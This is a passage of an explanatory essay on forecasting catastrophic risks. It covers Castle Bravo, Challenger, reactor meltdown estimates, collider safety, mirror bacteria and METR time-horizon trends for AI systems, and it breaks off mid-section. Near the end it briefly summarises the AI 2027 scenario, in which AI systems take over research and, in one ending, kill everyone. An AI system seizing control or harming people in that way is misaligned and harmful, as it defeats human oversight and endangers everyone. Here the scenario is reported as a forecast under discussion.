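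Suppose such an event has an 80% chance of happening within five years under model A and a 10% chance under model B. One person starts with a 10% probability for A (odds of 1 to 9) and another with 90% (9 to 1). If the event happens, it multiplies both people's odds for A by 8, raising their probabilities to 47% and 99%. A second, independent test with the same likelihood ratio and outcome would raise them to 88% and 99.8%. If the first event doesn't happen, both people's odds for A fall by a factor of 4.5. Either result is useful because both sides stated their predictions beforehand.

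A model that passes the test can still be wrong about other things. Someone can always propose a third model that agrees with A about the test and with B about the catastrophe. The two sides therefore also need a reason to think that the same mechanism produces both the test result and the catastrophe.

In 1919, British astronomers photographed stars near the Sun during an eclipse to test two rival predictions, which they had published before they left. Newton's theory, applied to light, implied that the Sun would bend starlight passing its edge by 0.87 arcseconds, and Einstein's implied 1.75. Two of their telescopes gave 1.98 and 1.61, which favored Einstein. A third gave 0.93, but the astronomers gave it little weight because they believed the Sun's heat had distorted its mirror. They decided this after taking the photographs, and historians argued for decades about whether it was fair.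 In 1979, astronomers remeasured the third telescope's photographs with modern equipment and got a figure much closer to Einstein's.

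## Which assumptions held when new technologies were first tried?

The first trial of a new technology may cause the disaster that people are trying to predict. Nuclear weapons, the space shuttle, nuclear reactors and particle colliders all raised this problem. The astronomers of 1919 did not face it, because they could photograph an eclipse safely whichever theory was right.

These cases are famous because something went badly wrong or people feared it would, so they are not a random sample. They show how predictions can succeed or fail, but not how often they do. They also can't include a trial that destroyed the world, because nobody would have survived to write about it.

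### Setting fire to the air

During the Second World War, physicists building the first atomic bomb worried that its heat might make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse. If the energy released by fusion made more nuclei fuse, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse.

Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the problem in an August 1946 report for Los Alamos, the laboratory that had designed the bomb. The reaction can spread only if hot air gains energy from fusion faster than it loses energy. They understood the main loss well. Hot electrons give off radiation, which escapes because air is transparent to it. For the gain, they chose assumptions that exaggerated the danger. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other, and most never get close enough to react, but in their most pessimistic calculation the physicists ignored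 this repulsion and treated every nucleus as a full-sized target. They also assumed that each reaction releases 17.7 million electronvolts, the figure for a particularly energetic one, and that all of this energy stays in the air nearby.

Even so, the losses exceeded the gains at every temperature. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that "no self-propagating chain of nuclear reactions is likely to be started." The losses came closest to the gains at a little over 100 billion degrees, where they were still about 1.6 times as large. A bomb would have to fission more than a thousand tonnes of uranium or plutonium to heat a large enough ball of air to that temperature, whereas the first atomic bomb fissioned about one kilogram.

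The physicists couldn't estimate the reaction rate, but they could put an upper limit on it, and a bomb that is safe at that limit is also safe at every lower rate. This is a good way to deal with an unknown number, but it doesn't protect against a mistake about structure. The physicists assumed that they had identified the reactions that mattered and how a reaction would spread. They admitted that some more complicated kind of burning might conceivably sustain itself, and they recommended further work because their argument was complex and had little experimental support.

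The atmosphere didn't ignite, but the report only partly counts as a successful prediction because it came a year after the first atomic test. Physicists had probably made similar calculations before that test. The report did come before the first full-scale hydrogen bomb test, called Mike, which released 10.4 megatons of energy in 1952, about 500 times as much as the first atomic bomb. (A megaton is the energy of a million tons of TNT.) In 1979, physicists at Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, calculated that no explosion could set off a spreading reaction in the Earth's air or oceans. Even if the oceans held 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, igniting them would take a bomb of about 20 million megatons.

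### The wrong lesson from Castle Bravo

In the Castle Bravo test on March 1, 1954, American scientists detonated a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in the Marshall Islands. Los Alamos National Laboratory gives the predicted yield as 6 to 7 megatons, and Brookings' *Castle Bravo* gives 5 to 6. The actual yield was 15 megatons. Radioactive fallout reached several inhabited atolls and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the fishermen died.

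The popular explanation is that the designers understood nuclear physics but left a reaction in the fuel out of their model. About 40% of the lithium was lithium-6, which produces tritium, a form of hydrogen that fuses easily, when a neutron hits it. The rest was lithium-7, which the designers supposedly treated as inert. But a fast neutron can also split lithium-7, which produces tritium and leaves a neutron free to cause further reactions. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, used the story as their main example of a model that failed in a serious, high-stakes experiment. *The Black Hole Case* (2009), a legal study of the attempt to stop a particle collider, repeats it.

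The story that lithium-7 doubled the yield is probably false. Bates and Chadwick (2024), in *Lithium Neutron Cross Sections During the Manhattan Project*, report that calculations with modern codes at Los Alamos show little of the yield coming from lithium-7. Colleagues at Livermore checked this with their own codes and got similar results. Scientists did know little about the reaction at the time. A paper published on the day of the test put the probability of one form of it at about a seventh of the modern value for the whole reaction, and by July scientists at Los Alamos had raised their estimate more than sixfold. But Bates and Chadwick suspect that the prediction was wrong because of some other weakness in the calculations, perhaps in the treatment of materials under extreme pressure, and say that nobody may ever fully understand the cause. Outsiders can't easily check the modern calculations,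 because the detailed results are in an internal laboratory report.

The historian Alex Wellerstein also doubts that the designers ignored lithium-7. In a comment on his article *Castle Bravo revisited* (2013), he explains that they were unsure how well it would burn and were already planning a test to find out.

The yield did not surprise everyone, either. *Castle Bravo* (Kunkle and Ristvet, 2013) reports that the scientists running the test had asked the designers for the largest yield they thought possible. The designers replied on February 18 with an upper limit that they did not expect the yield to reach but wanted safety planners to allow for. Kunkle and Ristvet say that 15 megatons was within what the scientists thought possible. William Ogle, who led the scientific group, had already ordered safe distances for aircraft based on his own, even higher limit. The general policy was to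 protect equipment against the most probable yield and people against the maximum. Kunkle and Ristvet think Ogle's caution may have prevented deaths in the explosion itself.

The Bravo test exposed about 665 islanders to excessive doses of radiation. Kunkle and Ristvet argue that the fallout would have reached inhabited atolls even if the yield had been as predicted. Union, a later test in the same series, released 7 megatons, and its cloud spread almost as high and wide as Bravo's. Every test at Bikini that spring left measurable contamination on Rongelap, one of the inhabited atolls.

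The more damaging mistake was to assume that most of the debris would disperse high in the atmosphere. Scientists concluded that this had happened in the Mike test, because monitors found surprisingly little contamination afterward. The nearest inhabited atoll had been evacuated before Mike, but planners tried to avoid evacuations for Bravo and the tests that followed, partly because of budget cuts. Much of Bravo's debris fell to the surface within hours. The bomb had exploded on a coral reef, which broke into particles heavy enough to fall quickly.

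Wellerstein points out that Mike's fallout had blown over the open sea, while the monitoring seems to have taken place only on islands. The planners therefore had no measurements from the places where most of the fallout landed, and in effect they assumed it wasn't there.

Kunkle worked at Los Alamos and Ristvet at a US defense agency, so both had some reason to present the planners favorably. Yet their account is in one way more damaging to the planners than the popular story, because ships could have looked for Mike's fallout at sea, while nobody could have measured Bravo's yield before the test.

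### Launching Challenger in the cold

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, killing all seven people on board. Hot gas had leaked through a joint in one of its two solid-fuel boosters, where rubber rings called O-rings formed the seal. The temperature was 31°F, just below freezing. Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz (2008), in *Bayesian Reanalysis of the Challenger O‐Ring Data*, use records from 23 earlier flights, which took off at temperatures between 53 and 81°F. (A 24th shuttle had also flown, but its boosters sank.)

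Each of those flights had six main O-rings in the relevant joints, 138 in total, and nine of them had heat damage. All four flights below 65°F had at least one damaged ring, compared with three of the 19 warmer flights. The evening before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended waiting until the temperature was at least 53°F. But the discussion concentrated on the seven flights with damage, where the effect of temperature is hard to see because the flight at 75°F had as many damaged rings as the one at 53°F. Including the 16 undamaged flights, all at 66°F or above, makes the pattern much clearer.

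Statisticians have often fitted a logistic curve to these data. In *Analysis of the Challenger O-Ring Failure Data*, the equation for the probability of damage to each ring is

log(odds of damage) = 5.085 − 0.1156 × temperature in °F,

where log is the natural logarithm. At 31°F, the right-hand side is 1.50, which means odds of about 4.5 to 1 and a probability of 82%.

Suppose instead that the risk follows this curve down to 53°F but rises no further at lower temperatures. The probability of damage at 31°F is then 26%, the same as at 53°F. This assumption implies one or two damaged rings out of six, whereas the first implies about five. Both assumptions fit the 23 flights equally well, which is why the statistician Michael Lavine criticized this kind of extrapolation in 1991.

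Even if the logistic form is correct, there are too few flights for a precise estimate. A conventional 95% interval around the 82% runs from roughly 16% to 99%. The data are also open to dispute. A version of the data that appears to count damage slightly differently gives 99% at 31°F.

Maranzano and Krzysztofowicz also consider logistic regression the wrong tool for predictions so far outside the data. They propose a Bayesian model in which experts judge how strongly cold affects the rings. The model gives a separate probability for each strength of the effect. This method still needs an assumption, but the experts have to state it and can use what they know about rubber.

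An O-ring in a space shuttle booster has to spring back quickly to close a gap that opens at ignition, and rubber stiffens in the cold. In the manufacturer's laboratory tests in 1985, a compressed ring at 75°F lost contact with the metal for 2.4 seconds, and one at 50°F had not regained contact after ten minutes. Without launching a shuttle, engineers therefore had a reason to expect the seal to work less well at 31°F than at 53°F, although the tests didn't provide a probability of disaster.

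Damage to one O-ring didn't necessarily destroy a shuttle, because each joint had a second ring as a backup. In 1989, Siddhartha Dalal and two colleagues estimated that the chance of the joints failing catastrophically was at least 13% at 31°F, and would have been at least 2% if the launch had waited for 60°F. The table compares the 13% estimate with other estimates of the danger.

| Basis of the estimate | Chance of losing a shuttle on one flight |
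|---|---|
| Managers' confidence in the design | 1 in 100,000 |
| Working engineers' judgment | about 1 in 100 |
| Laplace's rule, after 24 flights without a loss | 1 in 26 |
| Record of earlier solid-fuel rockets, allowing for two boosters | 1 in 30 to 1 in 17 |
| O-ring damage and temperature, for a launch at 31°F | at least 1 in 8 |

The managers' figure didn't come from any record of failures. IEEE Spectrum's *The Challenger Disaster* (1989) describes how NASA, the American space agency, arrived at such low numbers. A study published between 1979 and 1982 found that earlier solid-fuel rockets had failed catastrophically between once in 59 and once in 34 launches. The committee overseeing the study decided that newer designs would be safer and assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 for each booster, with 1 in 10,000 as an alternative. A 1983 study for the Air Force criticized this decision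 as arbitrary and concluded that the record suggested about 1 in 100. NASA's 1985 analysis nevertheless gave 1 in 100,000 for a fracture in a booster's case or joints. The physicist Richard Feynman, who helped investigate the accident, remarked that at this rate NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

A risk of 1 in 100 per flight makes a loss on the 25th flight about 790 times as likely as a risk of 1 in 100,000 does, so one accident was enough to discredit the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000. Over the whole program, two of the 135 shuttle missions ended in disaster, a rate of about 1 in 68.

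The committee had been right to think that the shuttle's boosters would do better than the older rockets. Only one of the 270 that flew failed catastrophically, and the old rates would have implied five to eight failures. But the committee had no evidence for such a large discount, and at 1 in 1,000 there was less than a one in four chance of even one failure. (NASA also redesigned the joint after the accident, so the later flights weren't quite the same test.)

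IEEE Spectrum reports that an early study for the Apollo program put the chance of landing someone on the Moon and bringing him back safely at less than 5%. Six of the seven missions that tried to land succeeded, and the crew of the seventh also came home. NASA officials understandably distrusted calculated probabilities after that and avoided numerical risk assessment, so they failed to collect much of the data that would have improved it.

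### Adding up the ways a reactor can fail

Nuclear engineers tried to calculate the probability of a disaster much more carefully. In 1975, a team led by Norman Rasmussen of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology estimated how often the cores of American power reactors would melt. By then, commercial reactors of the type they studied had run for a combined total of only about 200 years without a meltdown. If each of those years were treated as a trial, Laplace's rule would have given a risk of about 1 in 200 per reactor per year.

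Rasmussen's team estimated the chance of a core melt at about 1 in 20,000 per reactor per year. They listed events that could start an accident, such as a broken pipe, and then worked out which safety systems would have to fail before the core melted. Pumps and valves had failed often enough elsewhere for the team to estimate how likely each step was. Their most important assumption was about how these failures were related. If each of two backup generators fails once in 100 attempts, and the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000. If one flood can disable both, the chance may be far higher. The team made some allowance for shared causes, but a review for the American nuclear regulator concluded in 1978 that the team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its estimates.

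Power reactors worldwide have run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so at Rasmussen's rate we would expect about one meltdown. Three major accidents have occurred, at Three Mile Island in the United States in 1979, Chernobyl in the Soviet Union in 1986 and Fukushima in Japan in 2011. They destroyed five reactor cores, because the tsunami at Fukushima knocked out the cooling of three. That is about one per 4,000 reactor-years if we count cores and one per 7,000 if we count accidents. These figures leave out partial meltdowns in some early and experimental reactors.

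The observed accident rate is higher than Rasmussen's estimate but doesn't refute it. If the true rate were 1 in 20,000, there would be about an 8% chance of three or more accidents. Also, Chernobyl's reactor was a Soviet design that the team never studied. Neither the calculation nor Laplace's rule matched the observed rate, but the calculation was closer.

The team's calculations also indicated that small leaks and operator mistakes contributed more to the risk than the sudden rupture of a very large pipe, which had been regulators' main worry. Counting accidents could not have shown this in 1975. Four years later, at Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open and cooling water slowly drained out, and operators who misread the situation cut back the emergency supply.

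### Colliders and the evidence from space

Particle colliders accelerate particles to nearly the speed of light and smash them together. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) in New York started up in 2000 and the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva in 2008, some people feared that the collisions might destroy the Earth. They worried that a collision might create a black hole that would swallow the planet, a clump of "strange matter" that would convert ordinary matter into more of itself, or a disturbance in empty space that would spread destruction through the universe.

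Collisions like those planned for a new collider had already occurred in nature, although no machine had produced them. Cosmic rays, which are fast particles from space, have been hitting the Moon and the stars for billions of years, many with far more energy than a collider can supply. If these collisions were dangerous, the Moon and the stars should not have survived. Physicists could therefore treat the collider's first run as a repeat of something that had happened countless times, provided that natural and artificial collisions were alike in every way relevant to safety.

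When a cosmic ray hits the Moon, whatever it creates keeps moving very fast and may pass straight through, whereas a collider's two beams meet head-on, so the products can be slow enough to stay. According to Ord and colleagues, a 1999 study for RHIC dealt with this difference by considering cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space. Clumps of strange matter from those collisions would slow down in the galaxy's magnetic fields, end up inside newly forming stars and make them explode. The study used the number of exploding stars that astronomers see to derive a risk of less than 2 in a billion for each year of RHIC's operation.

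In 2005, when RHIC had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out a gap in the argument from the Earth's survival. Observers can exist only on planets that have survived, so we would find the Earth intact even if most planets had been destroyed. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument by using the date when the Earth formed. If such catastrophes were common, most observers would live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They concluded that the risk from colliders was less than 1 in a trillion a year.

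Ord and colleagues draw a general lesson from such errors. When experts calculate the probability of a catastrophe, they give its probability on the assumption that their argument is sound. Let X be the catastrophe and A the soundness of the argument. The probability that people need for a decision is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a report puts the risk of catastrophe at one in a billion. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is, then the risk from a flawed argument is one in a million. That is a thousand times the risk in the report, so almost all of the total risk comes from the possibility of error.

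Their evidence suggests that a 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. One analysis of medical journals estimated that between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers would have to be retracted if all journals received as much scrutiny as the best ones. The RHIC study took about 30 steps to reach its result, and even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of error overall. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a talk in which the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. No human argument is reliable enough to justify treating such a number as the actual risk.

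Ord and colleagues applied the formula to the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive at the time, the risk of catastrophe had to be below about 1.5 in 10 million to keep expected deaths below 1,000. If the safety argument had a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of catastrophe given a flaw had to be below 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume such a low figure without a substantial argument.

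But the result depends almost entirely on the assumed chance of catastrophe if the report's argument is flawed, and the formula can't supply that figure. If it is one in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total risk is only about two in a billion. Ord and colleagues concede that few people would claim to know the right number. A flawed argument can also have a true conclusion. Tegmark and Bostrom found a real error in the case for RHIC's safety, and after correcting it they arrived at an even smaller upper limit on the risk. The formula is best used as a warning against quoting tiny probabilities, since it can't determine how large the risk is.

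Multiple arguments can make a safety case stronger if they don't all depend on the same assumptions. In 2008, Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano gave three reasons why black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would be harmless. Several theories imply that such black holes would evaporate almost at once. If they didn't, black holes created by cosmic rays would probably keep an electric charge, so the Earth would have stopped them, and it has survived. If that argument also failed, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still observe. A catastrophe would require all three arguments to fail. If they were independent and each had a 1 in 100 chance of failing, the chance that all three failed would be one in a million. But all three rely to some extent on the same physics, so an error in that physics could make the chance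 higher.

Some critics complain that this reasoning would forbid everything, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil is safe. Ord and colleagues reply that there is no known way for a pencil to destroy the world, so *not* dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel out. They also apply the formula to their own paper. Even if there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and the report's one in a billion is right, the remaining 10% raises the estimate to about one in 10 million. The paper does now appear to be wrong about lithium, but the formula doesn't depend on that example.

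Both colliders have since run for many years without destroying anything. We would expect this whether the risk was one in a million or one in a trillion, so it doesn't tell us whose estimate was better.

### What the cases say for and against each approach

Mechanisms were most useful where people could test the important part separately. The manufacturer could chill an O-ring in a laboratory, and physicists could study how hot electrons lose energy without an explosion. Reasoning from a mechanism can also lead people to relevant evidence in unexpected places, such as cosmic rays hitting stars, which a list of earlier machines would not have included.

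Predictions based on mechanisms did badly when people overlooked an ordinary part of the process. Bravo's planners had some of the best nuclear physicists in the world, but the islanders suffered because the planners were wrong about where dust would settle. People can also keep believing a plausible but wrong explanation long after the event. The lithium explanation appeared in Los Alamos documents and popular books, and about 70 years passed before anyone published a correction based on modern calculations. People who study past failures to learn what their own models might omit should therefore check that the explanations of those failures are true.

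The shuttle provides the best evidence for using records. A crude failure rate from old rockets was much closer to the truth than the managers' estimate, even though the managers were right that the shuttle's boosters were better. But a record without temperatures implies the same risk on a freezing day as on a warm one, so it gave no support to the engineers who wanted to wait. Mike's fallout shows that a record can also look reassuring because nobody collected the bad results.

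Ranges worked when they covered the quantity that turned out to matter. The aircraft near Bravo kept a safe distance because Ogle had planned for the highest yield he could imagine, not the most probable one. His range for the yield did not help with the fallout, for which the planners had considered too few possibilities. Challenger shows that even a wide range can be enough for a decision. Whether the chance of damage to each ring was 26% or 82%, it was several times the 6.5% average of the earlier flights, and the launch could have waited for a warmer day.

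## Why do predictions about things not yet made or tried still differ?

The Bravo test and the shuttle flights eventually showed whose predictions had been closer. People who argue about an organism nobody has built, or about AI systems far more capable than any so far, have no such result yet. They often accept the same facts about what has already happened but disagree about which will still hold in new conditions.

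### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, gray ones are moderately harmful or mixed, and a black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. People have drawn many balls without finding a black one, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than careful policy.

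Bostrom's main example is an imaginary history of the atomic bomb. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult to make. He supposes instead that people could make one from a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Governments could not remove all three from the world, and a few people would destroy cities for money, for revenge or to see what happened.

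Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technology keeps developing, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilization extremely likely, unless they first greatly strengthen policing and global governance. He defines devastation as the death of at least 15% of the world's population, or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. He considers the question open, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be at all confident that the hypothesis is false.

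The physicist Michael Nielsen (2023) names a contrasting view, the Friendly World Hypothesis, in *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. He defines it roughly as the claim that people are extremely unlikely ever to gain capabilities that make the end of civilization nearly inevitable, even if policing and governance stay as weak as they are. The two hypotheses are not exact opposites, since both could be true if some technology were bound to kill a fifth of humanity but not to end civilization. Nielsen sees a continuum of positions between them.

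The record of past inventions is good evidence against a version of Bostrom's urn in which one ball in a hundred is black, since the chance of drawing 1,000 balls without a black one would be about 1 in 23,000. But if one ball in 10,000 is black, the chance is 90%. The record is only 1.1 times as likely if the urn has no black balls at all, so it is little help in choosing between these two urns. If the black balls lie near the bottom, because dangerous technologies depend on knowledge that people gain late, the record is equally likely with or without them.

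*A toy model for technological existential risk* applies Laplace's rule to the urn. After 1,000 safe draws, the rule gives a probability of almost 50% that at least one of the next 1,000 balls will be black. That figure depends on Laplace's starting assumption that every possible share of black balls is equally likely. Suppose someone instead gives a probability of one half to an urn with no black balls and spreads the other half evenly over every possible share. After the same 1,000 safe draws, her probability of a black ball in the next 1,000 is about 0.05%. The two forecasts differ by a factor of about 1,000, and the record doesn't show which starting assumption is better.

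Tegmark and Bostrom's point about the Earth's survival also applies here, because nobody would be left to record a black ball that killed everyone. It matters less for disasters that only just meet Bostrom's definition, because up to 85% of people would survive and could record them.

In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, Ćirković objects that the urn makes invention look like a series of random draws. Engineers build new technologies from existing ones by steps they can explain, so he thinks researchers could map which technologies lead to which and find the dangerous ones in advance. Finding one broken part among tens of thousands looks hopeless to someone who knows nothing about cars, but a good mechanic can do it because she knows what each group of parts does. Ćirković admits that a critic might call the map too complex to draw, and he answers mainly with examples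 of things that experts wrongly called impossible. Those examples don't show that this task is possible. The mechanic also learned from cars that had already broken down, whereas researchers would have to identify dangerous technologies before anyone had built them.

Invention also differs from random drawing in that it can be directed. Nielsen argues that random natural processes have produced only a tiny fraction of the possible arrangements of matter, while a person who understands the chemistry can go straight to the dangerous ones. This weakens the old argument that if an easy way to destroy the world existed, it would have occurred naturally by now. The cosmic-ray argument for the safety of colliders avoids this problem, because it concerns collisions that have occurred naturally in enormous numbers.

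Nielsen also imagines a planet with an atmosphere of carbon dioxide and sands made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants would never have seen one. But magnesium burns in carbon dioxide, and somebody who learned enough chemistry to make a little oxygen and a strong spark might set fire to the whole surface. Nielsen says he has done only basic checks of the chemistry. If it works, the inhabitants would have gone so long without a fire only because they didn't know how to start one.

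Nielsen doubts that anyone can test either hypothesis in the usual way, since both concern all the technologies people might ever invent. *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* similarly says the question can't be decided statistically until someone invents a technology that by default destroys civilization, or until nothing is left to invent. Nielsen thinks people instead rely on intuitions from their own training. Physicists and chemists have repeatedly seen simple rules produce shocking results, such as nuclear chain reactions, while economists mostly have not.

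In *Which Future?*, Nielsen (2026) suggests asking how vulnerable the world is at a given time, instead of whether it is vulnerable. In 1900 no country could have threatened humanity's survival, but by 1960 the great powers plausibly could. However, he opens with the doubtful lithium story about Castle Bravo. The test still shows that experts can underestimate a weapon, but it is weaker evidence that they missed something hidden in nature.

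His question is easier to investigate one technology at a time, as biologists have recently tried to do for an organism that doesn't exist.

### Bacteria in the mirror

Many of the molecules in living things are chiral, meaning they can exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth uses almost entirely left-handed amino acids, which make up proteins, and right-handed DNA. A mirror bacterium would have every such molecule reversed. Nobody has made a mirror cell, but chemists have made mirror proteins and DNA for decades, partly because the body breaks them down slowly, which is useful in a drug.

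In *Confronting risks of mirror life* (*Science*, 2024), Adamala, Agashe and colleagues warned that nobody should make mirror life. The 38 scientists included some who had spent years working toward it. In Think Global Health's *Mirror life addressing potential biothreat*, two of them estimated that it was 10 to 30 years away.

The scientists started from facts about ordinary organisms. Much of the immune system recognizes molecules by their shape, and a receptor that fits a left-handed molecule often doesn't fit its mirror image, just as a left glove doesn't fit a right hand. Doctors have seen what happens when recognition fails in people born with immune defects that let normally harmless bacteria kill them. *Mirror Bacteria*, an article from the American Society for Microbiology, quotes one of the scientists as saying that "a few chinks in your armor" are enough for that to happen. A mirror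 bacterium might evade many of these defenses at once, in animals and plants as well as people. Predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check might not recognize it either, and most antibiotics would not fit their targets.

A mirror organism would also need food. It could not use most of the sugars and amino acids around it, and The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* notes that the scientists accept this disadvantage. But some nutrients have no handedness, and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* explains that some ordinary microbes can already live on them.

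Each part of this argument is based on tested mechanisms. The new assumption is that the parts will combine as expected in an organism that differs from every known bacterium in thousands of molecules at once.

A critic at a National Academies workshop in the United States argued that the danger from mirror bacteria depends mostly on two assumptions, that they would have few predators and that immune systems would not recognize them. Some single-celled predators find bacteria by chemical signals that have a handedness, but others filter anything small enough out of the water. Many of the small proteins that animals and plants use to kill microbes work by electric charge, which would be the same in mirror bacteria. The critic also pointed out that mirror versions of the molecules bacteria use to attack human cells would not fit those cells.

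David Perrin, a chemist at the University of British Columbia, raised similar doubts. He thought the *Science* article exaggerated the danger but found the accompanying 299-page technical report more reasoned (American Association of Immunologists, 2025).

Some evidence on immunity is less reassuring than the critics suggest. Certain ordinary bacteria have right-handed amino acids in their outer coats, and people and animals can make antibodies against them. But according to *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma*, this response works without T cells, the immune cells that usually strengthen it and make it last. T cells respond to pieces of protein, and the body's enzymes probably can't cut up mirror proteins. People would therefore have some defense, but probably not a good one.

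Biologists can test part of the argument about mirror bacteria without making anything dangerous. The laws of chemistry are practically the same in a mirror, so a mirror bacterium surrounded by ordinary nutrients is in the same position as an ordinary bacterium surrounded by mirror nutrients. *Microbial Primer*, an introduction to mirror bacteria, recommends experiments with ordinary bacteria and mirror nutrients. These resemble Pearl and Bareinboim's method of carrying a result to a new population, and the reason to expect the result to hold there comes from physics.

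The critic's slides included such an experiment, in which a soil bacterium that grows well on ordinary glucose and amino acids grew far worse on their mirror images. The critic called this case extreme but thought a large handicap was typical.

A slow-growing mirror organism could still be dangerous, because a population expands whenever it grows faster than predators, viruses and immune systems destroy it. Suppose an ordinary bacterium grows at 100% a day and loses 100% a day, so its numbers stay level. A mirror version that grows at only 20% a day but loses only 10% would double its numbers about every week. If it lost 40% a day, its numbers would halve about every three and a half days. (These invented figures are continuous rates.) The experiment with mirror nutrients measures growth, but the dispute about filter-feeding predators and charged proteins is about losses, which biologists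 know much less about. I think measuring how well ordinary predators eat mirror-like prey would do more to settle this dispute than further growth experiments.

The two sides also disagree about when to decide on tighter rules. Zhu (2025), who leads a laboratory that makes mirror molecules, argued in *Nature* that a mirror organism is far beyond present science. His group needed nearly four years to make a mirror protein fragment of about 470 amino acids. It has been working on a simplified mirror ribosome, the machine that builds proteins, since 2016 and is still years from finishing. Nobody has yet assembled even an ordinary self-replicating cell from its parts. He proposes waiting until someone does before deciding, because a mirror cell would still be much harder to build.

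*Mirror Life* (2026), from the American research organization RAND, rejects this kind of waiting. It argues that once a mirror organism exists, the knowledge to reproduce it could spread quickly, so prevention is the only reliable defense.

Zhu's plan relies on a long delay between the first artificial ordinary cell and the first mirror cell. *Molecular Dynamics Simulations Demonstrate Reduced Antibiotic Affinity to Mirror Bacterial Targets* gives a reason to doubt that delay, since whoever worked out how to build a cell from its parts would have worked it out for both forms. Zhu would answer that chemists must still make each mirror part, instead of getting it from a living cell. He also doubts that anyone could take the shortcut of converting an ordinary cell into a mirror cell in steps. Steady progress on such a conversion would make his case for waiting much weaker.

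In February 2026, the World Health Organization expected treatment options to be limited to a few antibiotics, but thought that people should be able to develop new treatments (*Q&A on mirror biology and mirror life*, 2026). In July, Parker, Crawford and colleagues wrote in *Principles for Communicating the Risks of Mirror Life* (2026) that governments had not yet set out any policy. None of these assessments gives a probability of catastrophe that both sides would accept. But the dispute has divided into questions about food, predators, immunity and laboratory methods, most of which biologists can investigate safely.

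### How long a task can an AI system complete?

AI forecasters have plenty of measurements, but they disagree about how to extend them. METR, an American organization, tests AI systems on tasks of different lengths, measured by how long skilled people take to complete them. It fits an S-shaped curve for each system's chance of success, which falls as tasks get longer. METR defines the system's time horizon as the task length at which that chance is 50%.

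In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR gave a horizon of 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, a model that the company Anthropic had released the previous November. It also reported how quickly horizons had been doubling. If the doubling time is D days, a horizon of 320 minutes grows after t days to

320 minutes × 2^(t/D).

METR estimated D at 196.5 days for all models since 2019 and 88.6 days for models since 2024. The formula gives these horizons one year later.

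| Models used to fit the trend | Doubling time | Horizon after one more year |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196.5 days | about 19 hours |
| Since 2024 | 88.6 days | about 93 hours |

Nineteen hours is about two and a half working days, and 93 hours is more than two working weeks. Both forecasts assume exponential growth and use the same set of measurements, but they treat different past models as relevant, so choosing between them is a reference class problem. In 2024, developers began training models to reason at length before answering. A forecaster who thinks this changed how developers make progress might prefer the shorter period, while one who expects such bursts of progress to come and go might prefer the longer one.

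In March 2026 METR published a study of its own assumptions, *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results*. A correction that month lowered the estimated time horizons of recent models by up to 20%. At the faster doubling rate, systems improve by about that much in a month. After a year, the forecasts in the table differ by a factor of almost five, so the choice of trend matters far more than the correction.

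Newer results favor the faster trend. In March 2026, about four months after the release of Claude Opus 4.5, METR tested an early version of another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, and reported a horizon of at least 16 hours. By then the slower trend would have reached about 8 hours and the faster one about 14. But this is only one model, and the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated a doubling time of 4.2 months, using the task length at which systems succeed 80% of the time. Starting from the same 320 minutes, that rate gives about 39 hours after a year.

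METR also warned in May that its measurements above 16 hours are unreliable because its task set contains too few long tasks. The best systems have reached that limit, and even the lower forecast in the table is above it. To check either forecast, researchers need longer tasks, which are expensive because they must also pay skilled people to complete them.

Using these figures to predict effects on the economy or on AI research further assumes that success on METR's tasks carries over to other kinds of work. METR's tasks mostly have clear goals and a result that a computer can score. A system that finishes a 93-hour task of this kind might still fail at a 93-hour job that involves vague instructions and other people, and extending the curve can't show whether it would.

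### The curve in AI 2027

In April 2025 the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story of how AI might develop. In the story, AI systems take over most programming in 2027 and then speed up AI research until they far surpass people. The systems kill everyone in one of the story's two endings.

One of the forecasts behind the story extended METR's time horizons. Its authors gave somewhat less than a 50% chance to a curve that rises faster than an exponential, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes T months, the time needed for n doublings is

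T + 0.9T + 0.81T + … = 10T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ).

This total never exceeds 10T, however large n becomes. If T is 4.5 months, the horizon becomes infinite after 45 months. The table compares the curve with steady doubling every 4.5 months.

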